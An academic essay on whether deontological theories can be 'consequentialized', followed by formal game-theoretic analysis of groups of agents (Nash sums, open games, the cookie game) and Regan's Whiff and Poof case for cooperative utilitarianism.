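S. Andrew Schroeder warns that the tools of decision theory can mislead. Some decision theorists ask deontologists how to rank an act that has a 50% chance of fulfilling an obligation and is otherwise morally neutral. For a Kantian who thinks that obligations are to act on certain principles, the question makes no sense, because whether an act fulfils an obligation doesn't depend on chance.

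His other example comes from health economics. In 1996 Christopher Murray discussed whether a standard measure of ill health should reflect how evenly health is distributed. Murray cited much evidence that most people care about this, but he left distribution out of the measure because the evidence conflicted and the basis for the concern was disputed. A ranking of outcomes can include distribution, but the simplest ranking is a sum, and economists tend to depart from it only when there is strong agreement that they should. People using different notations may therefore reach different verdicts in practice, even if both notations can express the same ones.

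### Whether "good" means "worth choosing"

The assimilation argument is the only one of the three that supports premise 2, and it depends on Dreier's claim about goodness. S. Andrew Schroeder tests this claim on a deliberately simple theory from Robert Nozick, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. So someone who holds this theory has a reason to call happiness "good" and to use another word for respecting the constraint. On her view, goodness is one of two things that make an act worth choosing, so it can't be the same as being worth choosing.

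Most deontologists would permit a killing that averted a catastrophe, so one might object that constraints come in degrees too. Frances Kamm suggests building the exception into the constraint itself. If one may kill only to save at least fifty people, there is an absolute ban on killing to save fewer.

Merging the two parts of Nozick's theory into one ranking also hides some distinctions. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, and the benefit falls just short of what would justify this. A deontologist may think the act wrong although its outcome is better than that of any permissible alternative. In a single ranking that matches her verdicts, the act comes below every permissible one, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity. S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that these two kinds of wrong may call for different responses when we punish or forgive.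 Dreier could require a counterpart to match judgements about punishment and forgiveness too. But premise 1 covers only whether acts are right or wrong, so he would need a new argument that such a counterpart always exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates another difficulty with an example from Frank Jackson. Wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, and dreadful things if he raises only his left. If he raises neither, or only his right, things will be fine. He is free to do any of these, but he knows that if he raises his left arm, he won't raise his right. Some philosophers think he ought not to raise his left arm, because dreadful things would follow. Others think he ought to, because it is part of the best thing he could do. Both groups rank every outcome the same way but disagree about what he ought to do, so they seem to have two separate notions.

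These philosophers undermine Dreier's reason for believing premise 2, though they are not a counterexample to it, because they give different verdicts. Dreier could reply that they must disagree about the ranking after all, but Nair argues that this would attribute to one side a very implausible view of which outcomes are better.

### The compelling idea

The intuitive argument starts from what philosophers call the *compelling idea*, that it is never wrong to do what would make things go as well as possible. Many people who reject utilitarianism still find this idea appealing. Portmore hopes to keep it while replacing utilitarianism's unattractive verdicts with those of common sense.

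Hurley thinks the idea that we may always do what is best is appealing because it is ambiguous. It can mean that we may always perform the best *act*, which is attractive but true on nearly every moral theory. It can also mean that we may always perform the act with the best *outcome*. Only consequentialists accept this, and anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five has already rejected it.

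Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that the counterpart doesn't preserve the idea that one may always do what is best. Omar's theory forbids him to tell one lie to prevent five by other people, although most of us would say that five lies are worse than one. So the theory sometimes forbids him to do what is best in the ordinary sense. It does permit him to do what is best *relative to him*, but Mark Schroeder doubts that anyone grasps this notion before doing moral theory, and concludes that the new principle doesn't inherit the original idea's appeal.

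Portmore responded by replacing "best relative to you" with "what you have most reason to prefer", which needs no technical vocabulary. We have views about what people should prefer, and they can differ from our views about what someone should do. Suppose a rescuer called Sergio can save only one of two groups from drowning, and your child is in the slightly smaller one. You might think that Sergio ought to save the larger group but that you ought to hope he saves your child's group. The new principle also captures what utilitarians and egoists have in common, since both think we may always bring about what we ought to prefer.

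I find the resulting principle attractive on its face, but, as Sachs pointed out, a deontologist can accept it too.

A deontologist can agree that Mara should prefer the outcome in which she doesn't lie, and add that Mara should prefer it because lying is wrong. So that only consequentialists can accept the idea, Portmore now includes the claim that an act is right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome to the alternatives. Deontologists deny that claim, so the idea no longer gives them a reason to change their theory.

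Even someone who accepts the idea may think that consequentializing loses something equally valuable. Kamm, for instance, bases constraints on people's *inviolability*, their status as beings whom others may not harm in certain ways. A killer violates his victim but can't take this status away from her, because he was still not permitted to kill her. A ranking can place violations near the bottom, but acts don't produce more or less inviolability. S. Andrew Schroeder concludes that the intuitive argument can be no more than a helpful suggestion, since it requires each of us to weigh one attraction against another.

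### Which explains which

Mara and Omar now disagree about which fact explains the other. Omar thinks his lie is wrong because its outcome ranks low, while Mara thinks the outcome ranks low, if it does at all, because the lie is wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made the same point as Mara about broken promises long before anyone spoke of consequentializing.

*Deontology for Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post by Alicorn, uses an analogy with animals to show that two theories can give the same verdicts and still be different theories. If all creatures with kidneys had spines, and all creatures with spines had kidneys, we could pick out the creatures with kidneys without error by looking for spines, but having kidneys would still not be the same as having a spine. Alicorn calls a consequentialist theory that forbids the same acts as a deontological one its "consequentialist doppelganger".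 But a deontologist who objects to lying may be thinking of an oath she swore or of people's right to the truth, not of the state of the world afterwards.

One weakness of the comparison is that kidneys and spines go together only as a matter of biology, and we can imagine an animal with one and not the other. A theory and its counterpart agree in every possible situation, so Dreier could say that they are more like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

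An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem. A utilitarian thinks that acts are right because they maximise pleasure. A believer thinks that they are right because God wills them, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise pleasure. If God couldn't be otherwise, their verdicts agree in every possible situation. But if the believer became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that we should, whereas the utilitarian would not change his mind about torture. This is hard to describe as a difference in notation, since switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't give people new reasons to revise their estimate of the temperature.

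Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, agrees that a consequentialist who calls a killing worse because it is wrong "gets the explanation backwards". She has to say that the killing is bad in itself, and Muñoz argues that this undermines her reason for being a consequentialist. He thinks the compelling idea is compelling only if acting is simply producing an outcome. We don't feel the same pull about belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the good results don't make that a sensible belief, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. If some acts also respond to how things already are, such as to a promise or a right, good results may not be enough to justify them either.

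Muñoz then describes a villain who can make people disappear at will. In one case, five people will disappear unless he makes a sixth disappear, and he does. In the other, all six are about to disappear, he can save either the five or the one, and he saves the five. The effects are the same, but the villain kills someone only in the first case. Muñoz argues that if acting were simply producing an outcome, the killing could not be worse than the rescue. Counting the act as part of the outcome doesn't help, because the outcomes would then differ only if the acts already did. The acts differ in whether the one person was already under threat, which is a fact about the situation the villain responds to.

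A consequentializer could accept that acts differ in this way and still hold that only outcomes provide reasons. But she would need a new argument, since she could no longer appeal to the nature of action. Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, goes further and rejects the outcome-centred view of action. He thinks it replaces a person's desire to act with a desire that her action happen, which is a different attitude.

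Portmore replies that it is deontologists who have the order wrong. Whenever we act intentionally we aim at some end, even if only to perform the act, so it is natural that our reasons to act come from our reasons to want those ends. He also rejects the charge that the counterpart makes morality self-centred. Suppose the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard argues that on the counterpart theory, you must refuse because you ought to prefer that you yourself don't kill, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. Portmore answers that this preference can itself be based on her value. Because she matters as a person, you owe her respect. You should therefore prefer the outcome in which you don't use her as a means, and that preference makes killing her wrong.

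This explanation is coherent, and it ultimately appeals to the victim. The preference's contribution is less clear, since a Kantian can explain the wrongness of killing her directly by the respect you owe her. But Portmore and his critics agree that there is a fact about which explanation is correct, so both sides must reject premise 2.

### Reasons as part of the theory

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory's verdicts separately from the reasons for them. A *context* K specifies who is choosing, the set [K] of available options and any other relevant circumstances. A *rightness function* R gives the set R(K) of permissible options in each context K, and so contains all of the theory's verdicts.

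The reasons consist of two further components. One specifies which properties matter in each context, and the other is a relation ⊵ that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y ∈ [K]}.

An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every other available option. For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts outweigh smaller ones.

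Some properties of an option don't depend on the context. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu, but whether it has the most calories depends on what else is on offer. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only context-independent properties, like being vegetarian, ever matter. They assume that the description of an option includes everything that counts as a consequence of choosing it, and that the context includes only the situation in which the agent chooses.

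Dietrich and List's condition tests whether anything outside an option matters to how a theory treats it, which the same-outcome test ignores. If options are described by their consequences alone, two acts with the same consequences are the same option, and no theory can treat them differently. Consider a polite guest who will take any slice of cake except the largest. If we track the size of her slice, she is formally consequentialist, because she treats slices of the same size alike whenever they are offered together. But she isn't consequentialist by Dietrich and List's definition, because whether she may take a medium slice depends on whether a larger one is on offer. Their definition is more permissive than Brown's in one respect, since it doesn't require the weighing relation to be transitive.

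They apply it to their own version of a case from Bernard Williams, in which an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare the other nine if a visitor, Jim, kills one. A theory that forbids killing and otherwise minimises deaths makes two kinds of property relevant:

| Outcome | Relevant properties if Jim is choosing | Relevant properties if the captain is choosing |
|---|---|---|
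| Jim kills one | One death; the chooser kills | One death |
| The captain kills ten | Ten deaths | Ten deaths; the chooser kills |

Jim must refuse, and the captain must not kill the ten. Whether "the chooser kills" applies depends on who is choosing, so Dietrich and List classify the theory as non-consequentialist.

Ethical egoism shows how theories with two different structures can give the same verdicts. We could say that Mara's welfare matters when Mara is choosing and Omar's when Omar is. Each of these properties belongs to the outcome itself, so egoism is then consequentialist. Or we could say that the same thing matters for everybody, the welfare of whoever is choosing. That property depends on the context, so egoism is then non-consequentialist. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where rival theories can predict the same observations. Someone who wants only correct predictions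 may not care which theory is true, and Dietrich and List see Dreier as taking a similar attitude to ethics. They think anyone who cares about the reasons for a verdict should disagree with him.

The same move seems to work for the ban on killing. We could say that "Jim kills" matters when Jim is choosing and "the captain kills" matters when the captain is choosing, and the theory would then be consequentialist. Dietrich and List exclude such contrived substitutes by limiting which properties may count as relevant. But "Jim kills" looks no more contrived than "Mara's welfare is 10", which they would allow. So their definition, too, depends on first deciding how to describe the case.

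### What a pattern of choice can settle

Two theories that give the same verdict on every act have the same decision rule, so no test of the rule can distinguish them. The same-outcome test can rule out theories whose verdicts depend only on the tracked outcomes, but a deontologist's rule can also pass the test.

To find out whether Mara and Omar disagree, we would have to ask what would change their minds. Suppose each became convinced that their own lies are no worse than anyone else's, from any point of view. Omar would have to revise his ranking and then lie whenever one lie would prevent five. Mara could accept the same claim and still refuse to lie.

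## When consequentialist agents interact

Whether Mara could prevent five lies by telling one depended on what the other stallholders would do, and so far their behaviour has been a fixed part of her situation. If they are also choosing, and the results of their choices depend on hers, nobody's task is fixed until everyone else has chosen. Game theory studies situations like this. Its standard prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of options, one for each agent, in which nobody could do better by changing only her own option.

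In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the following *payoffs*, which measure how well each person does. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person cooperates, defecting brings 3 instead of 2, and if the other person defects, it brings 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both people would prefer mutual cooperation.

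The definition doesn't specify how agents reach an equilibrium. As Nardo points out, it requires only that each agent's choice is best given what the others do. An economist might explain the equilibrium by the agents' reasoning, a biologist by natural selection, and a machine-learning engineer by their training.

### Adding decision rules together

We can extend the definition to agents who don't maximise. Suppose one agent chooses from a set A and another from a set B, and a function g: A × B → R assigns an outcome to each pair of choices. If the second agent picks b, the first faces the task g(−, b), which assigns to each option a the outcome g(a, b). If the first picks a, the second faces the task g(a, −). Hedges (2016), in *Towards compositional game theory*, calls these tasks *unilateral continuations*. Each task is a single function that already accounts for everyone else's behaviour,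 so a problem about several agents becomes a problem about one.

Nardo defines the *Nash sum* of two decision rules ψ_A and ψ_B by

(a, b) ∈ (ψ_A ⊕ ψ_B)(g) exactly when a ∈ ψ_A(g(−, b)) and b ∈ ψ_B(g(a, −)).

It accepts a combination when each agent's own rule accepts her part of it, given what the other does. Hedges and colleagues had already named this condition *selection equilibrium*. If both agents maximise their own payoffs, the accepted combinations are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, writes this as "Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax", where ⊗ is essentially the same operation.

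The function g assigns outcomes to combinations, so it is a task whose options are combinations. The Nash sum takes this task and returns a set of combinations, so it is a decision rule. It is also a *group rule*, meaning a function from a shared situation to the combinations that the agents may end up choosing. We can add a third agent's rule to it in the same way, and the order in which we add agents doesn't matter.

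A pair of agents need not share the properties of its members. In the prisoner's dilemma two maximisers bring about an outcome that both like less than another they could have had. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing would rather have shown the other side, so the Nash sum returns no combination at all. (John Nash proved that a game with finitely many players and options always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but Hedges described extending this idea to other decision rules as an open problem.)

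Neither game shows that a pair of maximisers can fail the same-outcome test. In the prisoner's dilemma, no two combinations have the same pair of payoffs, so there is nothing to compare. In matching pennies, the Nash sum rejects every combination, so it treats those with equal payoffs alike.

### The cookie game

Nardo's example does show it. Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and their grandmother has given each of them a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she can take both cookies. If only Tommy is awake, he will cause mayhem and get them both into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, each child keeps one cookie.

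The numbers below fit this story if we count cookies and treat being in trouble as worth nothing. Angelica's payoff comes first.

| Combination | Payoffs | Would Angelica change? | Would Tommy change? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both awake | 1, 1 | No, she would get 0 | No, he would get 0 | Yes |
| Only Angelica awake | 2, 0 | No, she would get 1 | Yes, he would get 1 | No |
| Only Tommy awake | 0, 0 | Yes, she would get 1 | Yes, he would get 1 | No |
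| Both asleep | 1, 1 | Yes, she would get 2 | No, he would get 0 | No |

The group rule accepts both children staying awake and rejects both sleeping, although the payoffs are the same. It is therefore not formally consequentialist.

When we record only the pair of payoffs as the outcome, each child's rule passes the test in every task, but the group's rule fails. We could make the group pass by also recording who slept, but we didn't need that information to classify either child as a consequentialist. Whether the failure makes the pair deontological in any interesting sense is a separate question.

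### Agents who want the same thing

The failure can also occur when agents have exactly the same goal, so it does not require selfishness like that of Angelica, who would steal Tommy's cookie if she could. The next two games are not Nardo's.

Ann plays the piano, and Ben plays the violin and the cello. They are meeting to play duets, and both care only about how many pieces they play. Ann decides which sheet music to pack, and Ben decides which instrument to bring without consulting her. The table gives the number of pieces they can play, which is the payoff for both.

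| | Ben brings the violin | Ben brings the cello |
|---|---|---|
| Ann packs one violin piece | 1 | 0 |
| Ann packs one cello piece | 0 | 1 |
| Ann packs two cello pieces | 0 | 2 |

The violin piece with the violin is an equilibrium. If either of them changed alone, they would have nothing to play. One cello piece with the cello is not an equilibrium, because Ann could have packed two. Both combinations result in one piece, and the Nash sum accepts only the first. It also accepts two cello pieces with the cello, so Ann and Ben may or may not end up with the better evening. (Act-utilitarians can coordinate badly for the same reason.)

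Letting the agents take turns doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Mara and Omar find two £1 coins, and each wants as much money as possible. Mara is holding the coins. She can give Omar one, which settles the matter, or hand him both, in which case he decides whether to give one back or keep them. There are two ways for each of them to end up with £1:

| What happens | Mara gets | Omar gets |
|---|---|---|
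| Mara gives Omar one coin | £1 | £1 |
| Mara hands over both, and Omar gives one back | £1 | £1 |
| Mara hands over both, and Omar keeps them | £0 | £2 |

*Backward induction* solves a game like this by starting from the last decision. If Omar had both coins, he would keep them. Mara would then get nothing by handing him both, so she gives him one. This rules out the longer route to £1 each, although it leads to the same outcome. Hammond's teenager was in a similar position, since she could have stopped smoking after a few years but her later self would not have wanted to.

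Hedges explains that backward induction is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it excludes equilibria that rely on a player doing something she would never actually do. In one Nash equilibrium of the coin game, Mara gives Omar one coin, and Omar plans to return a coin if she hands him both. This plan never loses him a coin, because Mara doesn't hand him both. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium. Nash equilibrium, though weaker, still excludes the longer route, where Omar has both coins and would gain by keeping them.

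### Why the group fails the test

Whether a combination of choices is an equilibrium depends not only on its payoffs but also on what each agent could get by acting differently. In the cookie game, if Tommy is awake, Angelica can have one cookie by staying awake or none by sleeping. If he is asleep, she can have two by staying awake or one by sleeping. She accepts one cookie in the first case and rejects it in the second, as any maximiser would. The same-outcome test never compares her choices across these two tasks. But when we apply it to the pair, both tasks become part of one larger task, so the test compares "both awake" directly with "both asleep".

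This can happen even when the two combinations differ in only one agent's choice. If Omar plans to share, Mara gets £1 whether she gives him one coin or both, so she has no reason to prefer either. But giving him both also gives him the chance to take £2, which shows that an agent can change what others could achieve without changing the outcome.

Hedges and colleagues analyse a version of the three judges' majority vote that has the same feature. In this version, the judges care who wins. The first two want A to win, and the third wants B. The equilibria, with votes listed in order, are AAA, AAB and BBB. Contestant A also wins under BAA, but this is not an equilibrium because the third judge could make B win by switching to B. Under AAA, switching would not change the result. When the other two judges vote A, the first judge's vote doesn't affect who wins, but it determines whether the third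 judge could change the winner.

A group must pass the test if each agent's standard of acceptability doesn't depend on the alternatives. Suppose both children accept any option that brings them at least one cookie, whatever else they could have had. Their Nash sum then accepts the combinations in which both are awake or both are asleep, and rejects the other two. More generally, if each agent has a fixed set of acceptable outcomes, the group accepts exactly those combinations whose outcome is in everyone's set. Maximisers can't form a group of this kind, because whether a maximiser accepts one cookie depends on whether she could get two.

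Groups also pass if they choose jointly based only on payoffs. One such rule is to maximise the sum of the members' payoffs. Another is to choose any *Pareto-undominated* outcome, meaning that no other achievable outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Both rules determine which payoffs are acceptable using only the set of achievable payoffs, then accept every combination that leads to an acceptable one. They are therefore context-independent as well as formally consequentialist.

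In the cookie game, both rules treat the two combinations that give each child one cookie the same way. They also allow Angelica to take both cookies, since 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1 and no other combination would make Tommy better off without making Angelica worse off. A group that passes the test may still be unfair, and its members may not carry out the group's choice if left to themselves. For example, if the grandmother decides that both children should sleep, she still has to stop Angelica from getting up.

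*Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) treats Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency as ways of assigning a set of combinations to each game. Both therefore have the form of a group rule, but only the rule based on Pareto efficiency is sure to pass the same-outcome test.

### Why acceptable outcomes are not enough

A quantifier for the pair of children would record only that one cookie each is acceptable. If we tried to recover their behaviour from it, we would wrongly include the case where both children sleep, just as we wrongly let Mara lie for the same £100.

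The mistake matters when someone else's decision depends on what the children do. Suppose their grandmother wants to go to the shop, but only if they are both asleep. Since the children stay awake, she should stay at home. If we know only that one cookie each is acceptable to them, we cannot rule out that they are both asleep, so we might wrongly predict that she goes out. To add her to the group, we need to know which combinations the children may choose. Nardo defines agents by the options they choose for this reason. If agents were defined by quantifiers instead, we could not always describe the combination of two agents as an agent and combine it again.

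Hedges and colleagues compare the two approaches by defining a second kind of equilibrium. A combination is a *quantifier equilibrium* if its outcome is acceptable to every agent, given what the others do. A selection equilibrium requires each agent's own option to be acceptable to her. Every selection equilibrium is also a quantifier equilibrium, and the two coincide if every agent's rule is formally consequentialist. We can therefore use quantifiers to find the Nash equilibria of a group of maximisers, although we can't use a quantifier to represent the resulting group.

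When the agents themselves aren't formally consequentialist, quantifiers can fail even to find the right equilibria. Hedges and colleagues keep the three judges and the majority rule but change what the judges want:

| What the judges want | Selection equilibria | Quantifier equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Two want A to win, one wants B | AAA, AAB, BBB | The same three |
| All want to vote for the winner | AAA, BBB | All eight combinations |
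| All want to vote for the loser | The six with one dissenter | All eight combinations |

In the second row, AAB is not a selection equilibrium, because the third judge could have voted for the winner. It is still a quantifier equilibrium, because A wins however she votes, so a quantifier cannot rule out her losing vote. Every combination of votes in this game is a quantifier equilibrium, so the concept excludes none of them. Hedges observes that this is almost a tautology, since the majority's choice is always in the majority.

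Hedges also remarks that if a voter in a quantifier equilibrium cannot affect the result, any change in her vote leads to another quantifier equilibrium. The first row of the table shows that this is wrong. Under AAA, the first judge cannot affect the result, but if she switches to B, the votes become BAA, which is not an equilibrium of either kind. She has no reason to object to the new combination, but the third judge does because she can now change the winner.

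### Open games

Selection functions let us treat a group as one agent, but they don't describe how information passes between its members. Ghani and colleagues developed *open games* to describe this. An ordinary game specifies every player and payoff, whereas an open game is part of a larger game, with gaps where the rest will go.

An open game has a set of strategies and a *play function*, which determines the moves a strategy makes after each possible observation. It also has a *coplay function*, which passes information about results back to earlier parts of the game. The open game specifies which strategies are best responses to which, for every possible past and every function describing what will follow.

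Mara's half of the coin game, taken alone, doesn't specify what she would get by handing over both coins. We fill the gap by working out what Omar's strategy would give her. Handing over the coins is worth £0 to her if he keeps them and £1 if he returns one. With that value filled in, she faces an ordinary maximisation problem. Ghani and colleagues call this way of joining games *sequential composition*, and they also define a parallel version for agents who choose at the same time. If we combine any number of maximisers in parallel, the equilibria of the combined game are exactly the Nash equilibria of standard game theory.

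Ghani and colleagues give the prisoner's dilemma as a reason to allow agents who don't maximise. If the two prisoners acted as one maximiser, they would both cooperate instead of defecting, so a theory that treats groups as agents must allow other rules. For the cookie game, we must also allow rules that distinguish between options with the same outcome.

With the payoffs fixed, a pair of agents can be hard to tell apart from one maximiser. Ghani and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma with a single player who picks a number from 1 to 4 and wants the largest. Each game has four possible choices, one of which is always the best response. One version of their theory treats games as equal if their strategies and best responses match, so it equates these two despite their different numbers of players. They regard this as a technical side effect, which a more elaborate version avoids. We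 can see the difference between a pair and a maximiser when we vary the payoffs, as a decision rule requires.

Ghani's 2025 paper adds approximately best choices. An option is approximately best if changing each payoff by at most ε could make it exactly best. When agents choose at the same time from finite sets of options, approximating each agent's rule and then combining the rules gives the same result as combining them first and then approximating. For sequential composition, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole comes from approximate versions of the parts, and doubts that the reverse can be proved.

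Allowing approximation lets the children pass the test in this game only by making every combination acceptable. Angelica gains one cookie by waking when both are asleep, and changing each payoff by less than half a cookie can't eliminate that gain, so the pair still accepts only both staying awake. At exactly half a cookie, every combination becomes acceptable, including the one where Tommy gets them both into trouble.

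Another approach lets agents respond to each other's choices. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) describes open games as complementary to *meta-games*, in which players choose policies instead of single actions. Equilibria between policies can explain cooperation that the original game would not support. If Tommy's policy is to do whatever Angelica does, she gets one cookie whether she sleeps or stays awake, so both sleeping becomes an equilibrium. If his policy is to sleep regardless, they still get one cookie each when Angelica sleeps, but this is not an equilibrium because she could stay awake and take his. The pair now fails the test in its choice of policies, because the two combinations of policies have the same outcome but only one is an equilibrium.

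## Agents who share one moral goal

Angelica would steal Tommy's cookie if she could, so the two children unsurprisingly do badly as a pair. A group of sincere act-consequentialists ought to do much better. They all rank outcomes the same way, nobody gains from another's loss, and each does whatever has the best results, so one would expect them to bring about the best outcome they could achieve together.

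Consequentialists long assumed that if everyone does what is right, they produce the best world they can jointly produce. Fred Feldman named this the Principle of Moral Harmony. According to Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, a dissertation at TU Dortmund, no consequentialist challenged it until the second half of the twentieth century. Whether it is true became a more pressing question as utilitarians turned to individual conduct, because they then had to show that individuals' right acts together produce the best outcome. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, observes that the early utilitarians cared more about social and political reform than about personal decisions, whereas a later tradition, from Henry Sidgwick to Derek Parfit, Peter Singer and the effective altruism movement, treats utilitarianism mainly as a theory of how individuals ought to behave.

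### Whiff and Poof

They do not always add up. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of the resulting state of the world, which both want to be as high as possible:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

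Under act-utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its consequences in the actual circumstances, which include what other people do. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff can produce 6 units of value by not pushing or 0 by pushing, so not pushing is right. The same is true for Poof if Whiff doesn't push. So if neither pushes, both have done the right thing, even though they would have produced 4 more units if both had pushed.

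They would also both have acted rightly if they had pushed. Regan calls act-utilitarianism *indeterminate* because a group can satisfy it in several ways, with different results. The best pattern of behaviour is always one of those ways, since a pattern that one member could improve by changing only her own act would not be the best. So a group can achieve the best result only if every member acts rightly, but every member acting rightly does not guarantee the best result.

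The same-outcome test does not detect the problem, because the pair's group rule never treats equal outcomes differently here. It accepts the combinations worth 10 and 6 and rejects both combinations worth 0. Two act-utilitarians can fail the test in other tasks, as Ann and Ben did when they wanted to play as many duets as possible.

Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, can describe how the pair's obligations differ from those of its members. In one version for several agents, a person or group ought to perform an act if it is their single best option. One act is better than another if its results are never worse, whatever outsiders do, and are sometimes better. Nobody is outside the pair, so Whiff and Poof together ought to push. Whiff alone has no such obligation, because pushing is better if Poof pushes and worse if he doesn't. He has only two conditional obligations,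 to push if Poof pushes and not to push if Poof doesn't. If neither pushes, the pair has violated its obligation, although neither member has violated his.

### Four attempted rescues

One might reply that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in a similar case that rational agents of goodwill who know the facts, and know this about each other, will act as if they had planned it together. Regan agrees that both should push but denies that act-utilitarianism tells them to. If Poof fails to see this and doesn't push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push.

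Mackie's defenders could appeal to symmetry instead. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so the theory must require the same act of both, and pushing is the better way of acting alike. Regan answers by changing the numbers:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 3 | 4 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 4 | 0 |

If symmetry leads the two agents to act alike now, they get 3 at most. Both act rightly only when one pushes and the other doesn't, which gives them 4, the best result.

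Even if the two agents agreed to push, the problem in the original case would remain. If both broke the agreement, each could still say that he had done the best he could, given that the other broke it too.

Peter Singer and others have suggested that each participant should get a share of the credit for what the group achieves, however little difference she makes on her own. In Regan's counterexample, a benefit worth 50 units requires 60 participants, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. Fifty-nine people are already taking part, so if Jones joins them, he secures the whole 50. But his share of the credit would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so on this proposal he should stay out. Sharing credit doesn't help Whiff and Poof either, because if neither pushes, they have 6 units to share, and either would reduce this to nothing by pushing alone.

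### Falling short and making things worse

Whiff and Poof fall short of the best result, but following act-utilitarianism has not made things worse. If both had violated it, one would have pushed while the other didn't, and the result would have been 0.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a more serious fault. A moral theory gives people aims. It is directly self-defeating *individually* if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve those aims less well as a result. It is directly self-defeating *collectively* if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve each person's aims less well than if nobody had.

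Parfit argued that agent-relative moralities can defeat themselves collectively. Suppose two parents, who cannot communicate, can each spare their own child one day of pain or spare the other's child two days. If each protects their own child, as ordinary morality seems to require, each child is spared only one day. If each had protected the other's child, each child would have been spared two. The parents are in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither is selfish. Neither makes an individual mistake, because protecting their own child spares that child a day whatever the other parent does.

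Two act-utilitarian parents would each prevent the two days of pain, since both want the least total suffering for the children. In Parfit's view, a theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot be directly collectively self-defeating. Philosophers who consequentialize a constraint by giving each agent her own ranking lose this advantage. Their agents all maximise but no longer share a goal, so following the theory can leave each of them worse off by her own ranking.

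### Why no theory about acts can be adaptable

A shared goal prevents collective self-defeat, but Whiff and Poof may still produce only 6. Regan asked whether a different consequentialist theory could rule this out. He thought consequentialists want two guarantees. The first is that anyone who satisfies the theory, meaning she does what it requires, produces the best consequences she can in her circumstances. The second is that if everyone satisfies it, they produce the best consequences they can together.

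Act-utilitarianism gives only the first guarantee. A theory that required people to do their part in the pattern that would be best if everyone followed it would give only the second, because it would require Whiff to push even when Poof doesn't. Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it, whoever and however many they are, produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does. An adaptable theory gives both guarantees and also covers the cases in between.

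His main result is that no *exclusively act-oriented* theory is adaptable. Such a theory picks out a non-empty set of acts, such as pushing or not pushing, for each agent in each situation, and the agent satisfies the theory if and only if he performs one of the acts in that set. The set may depend on what other agents do, but the theory requires nothing else of the agent, such as a particular way of deliberating.

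Suppose such a theory were adaptable, and suppose Poof doesn't push. The theory picks out at least one act for Whiff. Any act it picks out satisfies the theory and so must produce the best consequences Whiff can achieve. Only not pushing does that, so the theory picks out only not pushing. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies the theory by not pushing. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory and produce 6. This contradicts the assumption that the theory is adaptable, since an adaptable theory guarantees 10 when both satisfy it.

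The argument depends on the structure of the case, not on the buttons, and Regan thinks it also applies to voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources. Giving Whiff and Poof an infallible method for finding the act that act-utilitarianism requires doesn't help, because both could use it correctly and still not push.

A theory that requires something besides pushing or refraining can ensure that Whiff and Poof both satisfy it only if they both push. Suppose a silly theory requires each to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to refrain while thinking of a number larger than any the other is thinking of. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff can satisfy this theory by refraining and thinking of a large enough number. But they can't both satisfy it by refraining, since they can't both think of the larger number, so they can both satisfy it only by pushing.

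### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan proposed a more sensible extra requirement. Under his *cooperative utilitarianism*, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences they can together, given how the non-cooperators behave.

Whiff must first be ready to do his part in a joint plan. He then works out who else is willing and able to cooperate, how the rest will behave, and which plan is best for the cooperators to follow. Next he checks whether any of the supposed cooperators has made a mistake. If someone has, he drops that person from the group and works out the best plan again. Once he finds no more mistakes, and the remaining cooperators have also stopped checking, he does his part.

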